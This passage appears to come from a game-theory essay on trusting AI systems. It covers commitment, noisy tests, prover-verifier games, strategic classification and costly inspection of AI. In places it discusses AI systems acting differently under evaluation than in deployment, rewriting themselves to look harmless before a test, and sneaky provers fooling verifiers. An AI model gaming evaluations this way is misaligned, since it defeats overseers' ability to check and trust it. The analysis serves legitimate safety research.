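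The outcome also depends on whether the user sees the system itself or only the policy behind it. Suppose the developer commits to a process that yields a safe system with a probability just above 2/3, and the user knows that probability but can't inspect the result. Trusting is then slightly better than refusing. The developer gets about (2/3) × 10 + (1/3) × 25 = 15 on average, and the user's expected gain is close to zero. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, proved that a leader who can commit to probabilities always does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The follower has no such guarantee. In the trust game, a user who sees only the policy can expect almost none of the 50 that a user who sees the system would get.

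A user could learn how likely a developer is to take each action by watching the developer many times. Conitzer's *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives this kind of observation as the reason for using Stackelberg models in security, where an attacker can watch a defender's patrols repeatedly before acting. If the attacker could not observe the patrols, Nash equilibrium would arguably be the more natural prediction. The paper covers the cases in between, where the attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's behaviour.

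Partial commitment can also hurt the leader. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies leaders who can commit only to staying within certain sets of actions. If those sets divide the leader's range of actions into separate intervals, the leader's payoff falls between its simultaneous-move and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, the leader can do worse than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game.

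### Seeing the move with a 10% error

Moving first and having the move seen are separate assumptions. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) kept the order of moves but made the observation of the first move slightly unreliable. The first-mover advantage disappeared, however small the error.

In the trust game, suppose the user runs a test that gives the wrong result one time in ten, whichever system the developer has built. If the developer is certain to build a safe system, a bad result must be a false alarm, so the user should trust anyway. But if the user always trusts, the developer gets 25 from an unsafe system and only 10 from a safe one, so there is no equilibrium in which the developer is certain to build a safe system. If the developer is certain to build an unsafe system, a good result must be a mistake, so the user always refuses. The developer then gets 0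 either way and has no reason to change. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and it has the same outcome as the simultaneous game.

The same argument works with an error rate of one in a million instead of 10%, because a user who is sure of the developer's choice learns nothing from the test. The prediction therefore jumps from trust to refusal as soon as the error rate rises above zero.

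Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one. In the corresponding equilibrium of the trust game, the user trusts after a good result and sometimes trusts after a bad one, and the developer is usually safe.

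First, the user will randomise after a bad result only if trusting and refusing are equally good, which requires the system to be safe with probability 2/3. Let p be the probability that the developer builds a safe system. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system with a bad result is safe is

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to 2/3 gives p = 18/19, or about 94.7%.

Second, the developer will randomise only if safe and unsafe systems give it the same expected payoff. Let t be the probability that the user trusts after a bad result. A safe system passes the test nine times in ten, so its expected payoff is 10 × (0.9 + 0.1t) = 9 + t. An unsafe one passes one time in ten, so its expected payoff is 25 × (0.1 + 0.9t) = 2.5 + 22.5t. The two are equal when t = 6.5/21.5, or about 30%.

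After a good result, the system is more than 99% likely to be safe, so the user wants to trust it, as the equilibrium requires. The developer gets about 9.3 on average and the user about 42.1, not far below the 10 and 50 they get with perfect observation.

With an error rate of e, the same steps give p = (2 − 2e)/(2 − e) and t = (10 − 35e)/(25 − 35e). As e shrinks, p approaches 1 and t rises towards 40%. Oddly, this means the user becomes more forgiving of bad results as the test improves, but this doesn't disturb the outcome because bad results become very rare. The equilibrium disappears once e exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, because so many unsafe systems then pass that the developer would prefer to build one even if the user refused after every bad result.

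### Which equilibrium to use as the prediction

The noisy trust game has two equilibrium outcomes. Either the user always refuses, or the developer is safe 94.7% of the time and the user usually trusts it. A modeller who reports only refusal is assuming that nobody randomises, and reporting only the second outcome requires a reason to rule out refusal.

Van Damme and Hurkens give such a reason. Their theory of equilibrium selection, built from earlier theories by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, selects the mixed equilibrium. In the trust game, proper equilibrium selects it too. Suppose the user plans to refuse and the developer is usually unsafe. Trusting by mistake then lowers the user's payoff much less after a good result than after a bad one, mainly because unsafe systems seldom get good results. Proper equilibrium assumes that worse mistakes are far rarer, so nearly all of the user's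 mistakes follow good results. Those mistakes benefit a developer with a safe system more than one with an unsafe system, since 10 × 0.9 is more than 25 × 0.1. The developer would therefore switch to safe, so proper equilibrium rules out the refusal equilibrium.

That argument works only because a refused developer gets exactly 0 from either system, though. In this version of the game, the developer has already built the system when the user decides, so it can't recover any money it spent on safety if the user refuses. If a refused safe system leaves the developer even slightly worse off than a refused unsafe one, the refusal equilibrium survives every refinement based on small mistakes, just as "withhold, restrict" did in the release game once the regulator's tie was broken. The case for the mixed equilibrium then needs a different argument.

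Bagwell's own example has this feature. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes the example's equilibria from the table below, which lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower: S | Follower: C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader prefers C whatever the follower does, so each player gets 4 when they move simultaneously. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader plays S, the follower answers with S, and the leader gets 5. When the follower's signal is 99% accurate, the game has three equilibria. In the first, both players play C. In the second, the leader plays S very rarely, and in the third, the leader plays S nearly always. The third equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate.

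Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested which one people play, using a game with the same structure. They gave 40 economics students each of three versions, in which the signal was perfect, 99% accurate or 90% accurate. In the noisy versions, the leader put a written decision in an envelope and drew a numbered chip that determined whether the signal would be correct. The experimenters then wrote the signal on the outside of the envelope. Each student played five rounds and never met the same partner twice.

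| | Leaders choosing S, first round | Leaders choosing S, fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect signal | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% accurate | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% accurate | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Bagwell's prediction does fairly well in the first round with 10% noise and badly after that. In a further session of ten rounds with the same noise, 3 of 11 leaders chose S at the start and 9 of 11 at the end. More leaders chose S because they learned that followers treated the signal as if it were the move. Over all the noisy sessions, followers received the S signal 212 times and answered it with C only 16 times.

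The leaders' final choices fit the mixed equilibrium, but there is less evidence on followers, because few of them saw a C signal once most leaders were playing S. The results also fit a simpler rule, in which followers just act on the signal they see. If users in the trust game just act on the test result, the developer gets 9 from a safe system and 2.5 from an unsafe one, so it should always build a safe one. The user trusts about 90% of the time under either explanation, so we would have to look at how often developers are unsafe to tell the two explanations apart.

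In a market with many users and published test results, the near-Stackelberg outcome therefore seems more likely. However, the students opened the envelopes after each round and saw whether the signal had been right, while a user may never find out that a system was unsafe. A follower in the experiment also lost 1.60 marks for either mistake, wrongly answering S or wrongly answering C. In the trust game, a user loses 100 through misplaced trust and only 50 through misplaced refusal, so a user might well be slower to trust a good result. A single decision about a new kind of system also doesn't allow ten rounds of practice, so refusal remains a serious possibility there.

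Later work examines how far the mixed reply extends. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that with several leaders and followers, and barring coincidental ties in the payoffs, equilibria with small noise approximate at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment can also lose its value if looking at the first move slightly lowers the follower's payoff. However, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment when the follower chooses how precisely to look. *Rationalizability and Observability* (Penta and Zuazo-Garin, 2018) shows that uncertainty about whether anyone can see the first move can by itself favour the earlier mover in some games.

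### Seeing only part of the move

Noise blurs the user's view at random, but a designer could also choose what the user learns. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) works out which outcomes such a designer can make possible. Its introductory example has the same payoffs as the internet provider's game. If the customer buys at high quality, each side gets 2. If the customer buys at low quality, the provider gets 3 and the customer gets 0. Without a sale, the customer gets 1, and a low-quality provider also gets 1.

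In the original tree, the provider chooses first and the customer doesn't see the choice, so each side again gets 1 in the payoff table, compared with 2 if the customer sees the quality. A mediator who privately recommended a plan to each side at the start could not improve on 1, because the provider would ignore any advice to choose high quality.

A cleverer signal gives the provider 5/2. A fair coin toss, seen only by the provider, assigns it high or low quality. The customer then learns only whether the provider followed the assignment, and buys if it did. In that case the quality is equally likely to be high or low, so buying gives the customer an average of (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the same as not buying. A provider assigned high quality gets 2 by following the assignment and 1 by deviating. A provider assigned low quality gets 3 by following it, the most it can get in this game. On average the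 provider gets (2 + 3)/2 = 5/2 and the customer gets 1. No signal can give the provider more, because the customer can always secure 1 by not buying.

The payoff table of the original tree misses this outcome because the signal depends on what the provider actually did, so it can be used to punish disobedience. Makris and Renou prove more generally that an analyst can find every outcome that some extra information could produce by imagining an all-knowing mediator who makes recommendations at each point in the tree, then looking for recommendations that the players would follow.

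The same device works in the trust game. Suppose an auditor instructs the developer to build a safe system with probability 2/3 and an unsafe one otherwise, and then certifies only that the developer followed its instructions. The developer gets 15 on average and the user gets 0, just as when the developer could commit to a probability. An accurate certificate that a company complied with its own safety policy can therefore persuade users to trust the company while leaving them no better off than if they had refused.

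### Prover-verifier games

Researchers who train AI systems against each other also have to choose an order of moves. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider a yes-or-no problem with two players. The verifier has limited abilities and does better the more accurate its answer is. The prover is more capable, but it does better whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. They hope training will produce a reliable protocol, in which the prover can convince the verifier whenever the correct answer is yes and no prover can convince it when the correct answer is no.

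Here, the prover's strategy is a complete rule for writing messages, and the verifier's is a complete rule for judging them. The verifier always judges a message after reading it, but may choose its rule before or after the prover chooses one. The problem can also become known at different stages. Together, these differences give eight possible orders, and a reliable protocol is an equilibrium in only three of them.

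| Order | Is a reliable protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes |
| Both at once, then problem | Yes | No |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No |
| Four orders with the problem before the verifier | No | No |

When the verifier moves first, it can adopt a sound checking rule, and the prover's best reply is then to supply real proofs where they exist. Any less reliable rule gives the verifier a worse result. If both choose at once, the verifier might ignore all messages, which leaves the prover no reason to write useful ones, and neither can improve its result by changing strategy alone.

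When the prover leads, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. This is partly because its loss is −log q, where q is the probability the verifier gives to yes. If half the correct answers are yes, uninformative messages leave q at 1/2 and the loss at about 0.69. If informative messages let the verifier put 90% on the correct answer, the prover's loss is 0.11 when that answer is yes and 2.30 when it is no, an average of about 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of overwhelming the public with misinformation.

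The four remaining orders fail for a more artificial reason. A verifier that picks its rule after the problem is known can pick "always answer yes" when yes is correct. This counts as a best reply in equilibrium, even though the verifier may have no way of working out the answer.

The trust game with a noisy test has a similar structure. If the user could commit in advance to refusing after every bad result, the developer would always build a safe system, and the user would get 45 instead of 42.1. Without that commitment, the user is tempted to excuse some bad results as false alarms.

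In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, a prover told a verifier where to look in a small image for a plus sign of a certain colour. They then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover to fool it. The verifier still made no false positives, and when they optimised the messages directly, 99% of its positive judgements were correct. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted false claims every time. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) applies the approach to language models, with a "sneaky" prover that tries to pass off incorrect solutions, and again ties reliability to an equilibrium in which the verifier moves first.

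### Strategic classification

A bank that lends on the basis of credit scores gives applicants a reason to raise their scores without becoming more creditworthy. Research on strategic classification usually treats the bank as the leader, because it publishes a rule and applicants respond. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order depends on how often each side adapts. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers tailor their emails to it, and the filter leads. If the email provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to consider how the filter will react, so they lead.

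In their linear regression example, people can shift their features by a distance of up to B to raise their predicted score, and the decision-maker wants accurate predictions. This illustration uses B = 2 and a true relationship of strength 1, and leaves out the error that no rule could remove.

| | Decision-maker leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance people shift their features | 2 | 1 |
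| Weight the rule puts on the features | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Decision-maker's avoidable loss | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| People's average gain in score | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both sides do better when the people move first. If the decision-maker moves first, it puts little weight on the features because it expects people to shift them as far as they can. When the people move first, they hold back because they know that more manipulation would make the decision-maker discount their features further. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues also found gaps in favour of the people moving first in simulations of logistic regression, though the gaps vanished when manipulation was limited or costly enough.

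The example treats the people as one player. Drivers for ride-sharing platforms have sometimes acted as one by logging off together to trigger higher fares. But a lone applicant who holds back has almost no effect on the bank's rule, so a large, uncoordinated population may be unable to lead even if it adapts slowly. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) models the people as separate players who choose simultaneously, but keeps the decision-maker as leader.

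Updating more slowly also makes a player the leader only if that player anticipates how the other will react. In another of Anil and colleagues' experiments, the verifier updated five times for every update by the prover. Based on speed alone, the prover would be the leader. That order fails in theory, yet training produced a reliable protocol. The prover adjusted to the verifier's current rule without anticipating the verifier's reactions, so it did not behave as a Stackelberg leader.

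In much of the field, the decision-maker still moves first, as in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), but recent papers have relaxed assumptions about what the other side sees and how it responds. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people may have to learn from experience how to respond, and with some kinds of learner the decision-maker can keep making mistakes forever even though a perfect rule exists. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) lets the decision-maker draw its rule at random but shows people the rule it drew before they respond, like a user who sees the developer's system and not just its policy. *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games* (2026) extends the question to long chains of agents that move one after another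 and lets the designer choose their order.

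## Adding a chance to inspect the AI before trusting it

So far the user has seen the developer's system without effort, through an unreliable test, or not at all. In practice, finding out what an AI system will do takes effort, and the user can choose whether to make it. Kovařík and colleagues model this choice with "simulation games". In these games, one player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn exactly what the other player's AI will do, for example by reading its source code or running a copy in a sandbox, and then play the best reply. A player who chooses not to do this has the same options as in the original game.

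The developer picks a system without knowing whether the user will inspect it. The developer is therefore the strategic player, and the system just does what the developer built it to do. In the model, the user also deals with the same system they inspected, and that system is assumed to behave the same way under inspection as in real use. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that this last assumption may fail for advanced systems.

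### Inspection at a cost of 10

Suppose inspecting the system in the trust game lowers the user's payoff by 10. After inspecting, the user trusts a safe system and refuses an unsafe one. The option to inspect adds one row to the payoff table.

| | Developer: safe | Developer: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **User: trust blindly** | 50, 10 | −100, 25 |
| **User: inspect** | 40, 10 | −10, 0 |
| **User: refuse** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

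In any equilibrium with inspection, both sides must randomise. If the user always inspected and the developer always supplied a safe system, as we might hope, the user could raise their payoff by 10 by trusting blindly instead. The developer would then do better with an unsafe system. Each side will randomise only if its options are equally good.

Let d be the probability that the system is unsafe. Trusting blindly gives the user 50(1 − d) − 100d = 50 − 150d on average. Inspecting gives 50(1 − d) − 10 = 40 − 50d. The two are equal when d is 10%, where the user gets 35 on average.

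Let s be the probability that the user inspects, and suppose the user otherwise trusts blindly. A safe system gives the developer 10 in both cases. An unsafe system gives the developer 25 when the user trusts blindly and 0 when the user inspects, for an average of 25(1 − s). The safe payoff and the average unsafe payoff are equal when s is 60%, so the developer gets 10 either way.

In this equilibrium the user ends up with an unsafe system 4% of the time (10% × 40%), and inspection catches an unsafe system another 6% of the time. Both sides do much better than the 0 they get from refusal. For comparison, the free test with a 10% error rate gave the user about 42.1 and the developer 9.3. The same calculation applies to Alice and Bobble, the AI company that might steal her savings. If a programmer charges $7,000 to check the code, Bobble defects 7% of the time and Alice has the code checked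 five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

Refusal is still a Nash equilibrium, but the user must now believe the chance of an unsafe system is at least 80%, compared with one in three without inspection. Below 80%, the expected gain from inspecting rather than refusing, 40 − 50d, is positive, so the user would rather inspect. Kovařík and colleagues express this using the value of information, which is how much more the inspector would get on average by knowing the other side's action before choosing. An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium exactly when the cost of inspection is at least as high as this value. If the developer is certain to supply an unsafe system, the user has nothing to learn, so refusal remains an equilibrium even when inspection is free.

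Proper equilibrium, which assumes that players make worse mistakes much less often, rules out refusal here, as it did with the noisy test. If the developer nearly always builds an unsafe system, inspecting by mistake lowers the user's payoff by about 10 and trusting blindly by mistake lowers it by about 100, so nearly all of the user's mistakes are inspections. Inspections benefit only a developer with a safe system, so the developer would switch to building one. As before, proper equilibrium does not rule out refusal if a safe system costs even slightly more to build.

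### What happens when inspection gets cheaper

With a cost of c, the same steps give d = c/100, and the user gets 50 − 1.5c. The probability of inspection doesn't depend on c.

| Cost of inspection | System is unsafe | User inspects | User gets | Developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 48.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 60% | 35 | 10 |
| 30 | 30% | 60% | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | at least 1/3 of the time | never | 0 | 0 |

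The first three rows show the equilibrium with inspection. It disappears once the cost exceeds 33⅓, and only refusal remains.

When the cost of inspection falls, the developer becomes more honest, but the user doesn't inspect more often, because the user's inspection rate has to keep the developer indifferent between honesty and dishonesty, and the developer's payoffs don't depend on the cost of inspection. Kovařík and colleagues generalize this to any finite game, proving that the possible costs divide into finitely many intervals. Each equilibrium at one cost can be extended to the other costs in the same interval by keeping the inspector's strategy fixed and changing the inspected player's strategy linearly with the cost.

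They also consider extreme inspection costs. If somebody pays the inspector to inspect, making the cost negative, the inspector always does so, and the outcome is one that could arise if the other player moved first and the inspector saw the move. If the cost exceeds the gap between the inspector's highest possible payoff and the payoff the inspector can guarantee, the inspector never inspects. That gap is 50 in the trust game, though inspection stops being worthwhile at a much lower cost.

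The developer can influence the cost of inspection. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) treat this cost as fixed in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, but they note that a developer who wants to be trusted could lower it by making the system easier to understand or subsidising the inspection, while one with hostile aims could raise it by obfuscating the design. They doubt that a subsidy could make inspection free, because the user would be tempted to inspect carelessly and keep the money.

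In the trust game, the developer gains 10 by lowering the cost of inspection from above 33⅓ to below it, assuming the two sides then reach the equilibrium with inspection. It gains nothing from further reductions, although each unit is worth 1.5 to the user. If documentation and access are expensive to provide, we should expect a developer to provide just enough to make inspection worthwhile, which leaves the user with very little.

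### If the user can commit to inspecting

The user gets 35 instead of 40 because the developer knows that the user is tempted to skip the inspection. Suppose the user removes the temptation, for instance by paying an auditor in advance and showing the developer the receipt. The developer then gets 10 from a safe system and 0 from an unsafe one, so it always supplies a safe one, and the user gets 50 − 10 = 40.

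A user who can commit to a probability of inspecting can do even better. If the user inspects slightly more than 60% of the time, the developer's best choice is to build a safe system, and the user gets almost 50 − 6 = 44. This works only if the developer believes the user will inspect that often and doesn't find out before building the system whether an inspection is coming.

Kovařík has since argued that the two papers on simulation make evaluation look less useful than it is, because they look for Nash equilibria in games where inspection is the only tool. Even if evaluation can't secure cooperation by itself, it may make cooperation much cheaper to secure when combined with commitments, reputation or penalties. *The Argument*, a web page from a research project on the limits of AI evaluation, gives an example in which cooperation requires a credible threat of punishment worth $100,000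 without evaluation, but only a credible promise to spend $100 on a test with it.

How much evaluation saves depends on what it replaces. In the trust game, the developer could win the user's trust without inspection if it could credibly give up the extra 15 it would gain by cutting corners. With inspection, the user has to give up the 10 they would save by skipping it. That saving is modest, far from thousandfold. Still, showing someone a receipt for an audit is probably easier than proving that one will resist temptation later, so the argument seems right about the direction of the effect.

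*The Argument* adds that evaluation does little unless somebody acts on the result. In the trust game, the user needs no extra incentive to act on it, because refusing a system known to be unsafe is already the best reply. This changes when inspection reveals only the probability that the system is safe.

### If the AI can randomise unpredictably

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer's original model lets the inspector predict everything, including the outcome of any random choice the AI makes. The 2024 paper by Kovařík and colleagues instead allows the AI a source of randomness that nobody can predict, so inspection reveals the probabilities of its actions but not the action it will take. If a robot playing rock-paper-scissors chose each move at random with equal probability, this kind of inspection would be useless, whereas the original kind would let the inspector win every round.

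Suppose the developer in the trust game can build a system that is safe with any probability p it chooses. A user who inspects the system learns p and, as before, trusts it if p is at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the user is indifferent, but the paper assumes that the inspector breaks ties in the other player's favour. A trusted system that is safe 2/3 of the time gives the developer 15 on average, compared with 10 for one that is always safe. A developer that planned to supply a fully safe system would therefore make it safe only 2/3 of the time, because the user would still trust it.

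To recover the cost of inspection, the user would need an average payoff from trusting, 150p − 100, of at least 10, so p would have to be at least 11/15, or about 73%. But the user has already spent the 10 when deciding whether to trust, and the developer knows this, so it offers only the 2/3 system. Trusting that system gives the user 0, which leaves −10 after the cost of inspection, so inspecting is worse than refusing at the outset. If the user trusted without inspecting, the developer would exploit that trust with a fully unsafe system, so the only equilibrium outcome is refusal.

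In the previous section, a developer who committed to a probability just above 2/3 could win the user's trust, because the user knew the probability at no cost. Here any cost of learning it, however small, prevents the deal. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, found the same effect in several standard models of competition between firms. The results may agree because a firm can usually adjust its output or price by small amounts, much as this developer can adjust p.

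Morgan and Vardy also found that commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational and sometimes choose an inferior option. This helps the developer somewhat, since a few users might inspect out of habit. It helps those users less, because they would still get nothing from a system that is safe 2/3 of the time.

Committing only to inspect leaves the user with −10, but if the user also commits to refusing any system that isn't certain to be safe, the developer supplies a fully safe one and the user gets 40 again. This takes far more resolve than paying an auditor in advance, because a user who finds that a system is 99% safe would have to turn down an expected gain of 48.5. A lower standard is easier to uphold, but to end up with a payoff of v, the user must be able to turn down a gain of nearly v + 10. Kovařík has informally suggested this remedy, and also the alternative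 that the developer commit to a system that doesn't randomise.

Repeated testing is another way to deal with randomness. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a tester may run an AI agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves well every time. A misaligned agent that can't tell tests from deployment then behaves well most or all of the time, because any lapse might prevent its deployment. However, the model fixes the probability of another test, so it assumes the commitment that the user in the trust game lacks.

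### What the AI sees before it acts

The return to refusal holds for a whole class of games. Suppose the inspected player sees the inspector's move in the underlying game before acting, and always picks a reply that no other reply would improve on for both players. Kovařík and colleagues prove that inspecting probabilities then never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. A system that can tailor its behaviour to each possible move can respond to every alternative move as harshly as possible, which leaves the inspector with only what it could have guaranteed anyway. The inspector then has no reason to give up any payoff for an inspection. The trust game belongs to this class because it has the same table as a tree in which the user moves first and the developer sees the move.

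The result changes if the user can choose how much to trust the system and the system can't tell how much she chose. In the paper's example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. She can also route the business through a safer bank, which halves the profits but cuts the possible theft to a quarter. The table below shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
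|---|---|---|
| **Alice: full trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice: partial trust** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice: walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Bob can no longer make the robot so unreliable that Alice is indifferent between trusting it and walking out, because she switches from full to partial trust once it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, which lowers Bob's payoff. At 88% she still makes a profit. If inspection costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob supplies a robot that cooperates 88% of the time with probability 92%, and one that always defects with probability 8%. Alice inspects about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without inspecting. She gets about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, compared with 0 each if she walks out.

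The general theorem requires that the inspected player have only two actions, cooperate and defect, and that walking out give both players 0. Each level of trust must benefit both players if the inspected player cooperates and hurt the inspector if the inspected player defects, with larger stakes at higher levels. A technical condition also keeps the inspector from mixing levels of trust to change the other player's payoff. Some partial level must have a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. For example, a gain of 10 against a loss of 25 is better than a gain of 20 against a loss of 100. A partial level that halved both the gain and the loss would add nothing, because Alice could get the same result by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. The inspected player's payoff from cooperating under full trust must also be high enough relative to the other payoffs. If these conditions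 hold and inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by little enough, the game with inspection has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

If the robot could see which bank Alice had used, the earlier theorem would apply and inspection would be useless again. The value of inspection therefore depends on whether the analyst draws the tree so that the AI's information set includes both levels of trust.

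Inspection can also help when the players have to coordinate. Suppose they must first choose the same project from several, or opt out, and then play a trust game within that project. Without inspection, both opt out. Inspection makes both better off if the burden of inspecting is small enough, if they favour different projects, and if the AI does badly enough when the inspector leaves a project. The AI usually prepares for the inspector's favourite project but sometimes for its own, so the inspector has something useful to learn even though the AI can randomise within each project.

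### Games in which inspection does harm

When the AI is fully predictable, the main positive theorem applies to what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game if the inspected player could publicly commit to an action. The theorem also requires that when the inspector has several best replies to an action, they all give the inspected player the same payoff. Under these conditions, every sufficiently low inspection cost allows an equilibrium with inspection that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. The trust game meets both conditions, and any positive cost below 33⅓ is low enough.

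Outside this class the effects vary. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, inspection can only help the inspector. In another game, the only equilibrium without inspection gives the inspector 2 and the other player 1. Free inspection adds a second equilibrium with these payoffs reversed, because the inspected player can now act as a leader. In that equilibrium, the inspector is worse off than without the ability to inspect, even though using it is voluntary. In some other games, both players benefit only if inspection is neither free nor prohibitively expensive.

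Cheap inspection can even harm both sides. Suppose two people can start a business that would give each of them 100. The second would keep the profits in an account protected by a four-letter password, which the first could try to guess. A correct guess gives the first person 200 and leaves the second with −10, but a wrong guess sends the first to jail, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk, so they go into business. If the first person could cheaply predict the second's choices, including the password, stealing would be profitable. The second person would foresee this and decline to start the business, so neither would get the 100.

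Kovařík has cautioned against accepting this result without qualification, because the second player would have a reason to make its AI harder to inspect, and inspection would then no longer be easy. This objection is fair when the player still controls access to the AI, but a developer that has published its model's weights can't easily take them back.

No simple test separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones in general. Both papers prove that it is computationally hard to determine whether inspection adds an equilibrium that improves on the original ones. The 2023 paper identifies an easier case, games with generic payoffs, which are drawn at random so that ties have probability zero. In these games, if inspecting lowers the inspector's payoff by a small enough amount, an analyst can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the number of cells in the table. But tables that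 come from trees often have ties, like the row of zeros for refusal in the trust game, and finding the equilibria can then be as hard as solving an arbitrary game.

Unpredictable randomness makes inspection useless in the trust game, but it solves the password problem, because a randomly generated password stays secret even if the other side can inspect the program that generates it. Kovařík and colleagues use this to prove that in some games inspection makes both players better off only if it reveals the probabilities of actions and not the exact actions. A developer with secrets to protect might therefore let users examine its model but not the random numbers the model draws.

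## Who counts as one player

In the inspection game, the developer was the player and the AI system was only something the developer chose. An analyst could instead make the AI the player. Analysts face similar choices about what counts as one player when two copies of a model interact, or when one system acts several times without remembering its earlier actions.

### The AI or whoever selected it

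Kovařík distinguishes the AI that a user can evaluate from the "upstream" entity that determined what that AI would be like. The user may be able to read the AI's code, but usually can't see the reasoning that led to this AI rather than another. In Kovařík's view, the user's strategic interaction is with the upstream entity, and the AI is a fixed policy, possibly one that randomises.

The upstream entity can be a model as well as a company. If a language model writes a program and the user can test only the program, the model is upstream. It can also be an earlier version of the same AI. An AI that is unobserved today but expects an evaluation next week could rewrite itself to look harmless, so today's version is upstream of next week's. Which entity is upstream also depends on what the user can examine. A user who reads the reasoning behind one answer is evaluating one run of the model,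 so the model as a whole is upstream. If the user tests the whole model, whoever trained it is upstream.

In the simplest tree, nobody upstream anticipates the evaluation. A chance event replaces the developer's decision, and the system is unsafe with some fixed probability d. The user has no reason to randomise. If inspection costs 10 and d is 20%, the user always inspects and gets a payoff of 30. If the cost of inspection falls to 1, the payoff rises to 39, but 20% of systems are still unsafe because nobody upstream responds to inspection. With a strategic developer, who does respond, the same fall in cost reduced the share of unsafe systems from 10% to 1% and raised the user's payoff from 35 to 48.5.

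Kovařík thinks this simple tree is usually unrealistic, because developers know that others will test their systems. Even if nobody plans around the tests, when a training process or a market discards systems that fail them, the remaining systems look as if somebody had chosen them to pass. It may therefore be more accurate to draw the training process as a player than as chance. The analogy is limited, though, because selection responds only to past tests, while a strategic developer can prepare for future ones.

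The user may also not know whether the AI comes from a strategic source. Kovařík sketches a game tree for this case in which chance first draws the type of AI, and only some types pursue a goal. Suppose 80% of systems are always safe and 20% come from a strategic source with the developer's payoffs. At most 20% of systems can then be unsafe. Inspecting reduces the user's payoff by 10 but still gives an expected payoff of at least 30, so refusal is no longer an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the strategic source supplies unsafe systems half the time, which makes 10% of all systems unsafe, and the user inspects 60% of the time. A strategic AI can face less inspection when it is rarer. If the strategic share is only 5%, all of those systems are unsafe, but the user trusts without inspecting because inspection would lower the user's expected payoff.

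### Two copies or one policy

Kovařík imagines identical twins who have had the same experiences and tend to make the same choices. A fairy gives them a magic box that will produce a million dollars for them to split if they leave it alone until morning. If either tries to grab it sooner, some or all of the money may disappear. Neither twin cares about the other. Kovařík says many game theorists would see this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They would therefore advise sneaking to the box at night. Kovařík considers it obvious that a twin who wants money should leave the box alone, because the other twin will do the same.

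Copies of an AI model can be more alike than identical twins. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs.

| | Other copy: cooperate | Other copy: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **This copy: cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **This copy: defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the copies are two independent players, each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. If they are instead one policy that cooperates with probability p in both places, each copy's average payoff is 2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p. This is highest at p = 1, so the best policy is to always cooperate, and each copy gets 2.

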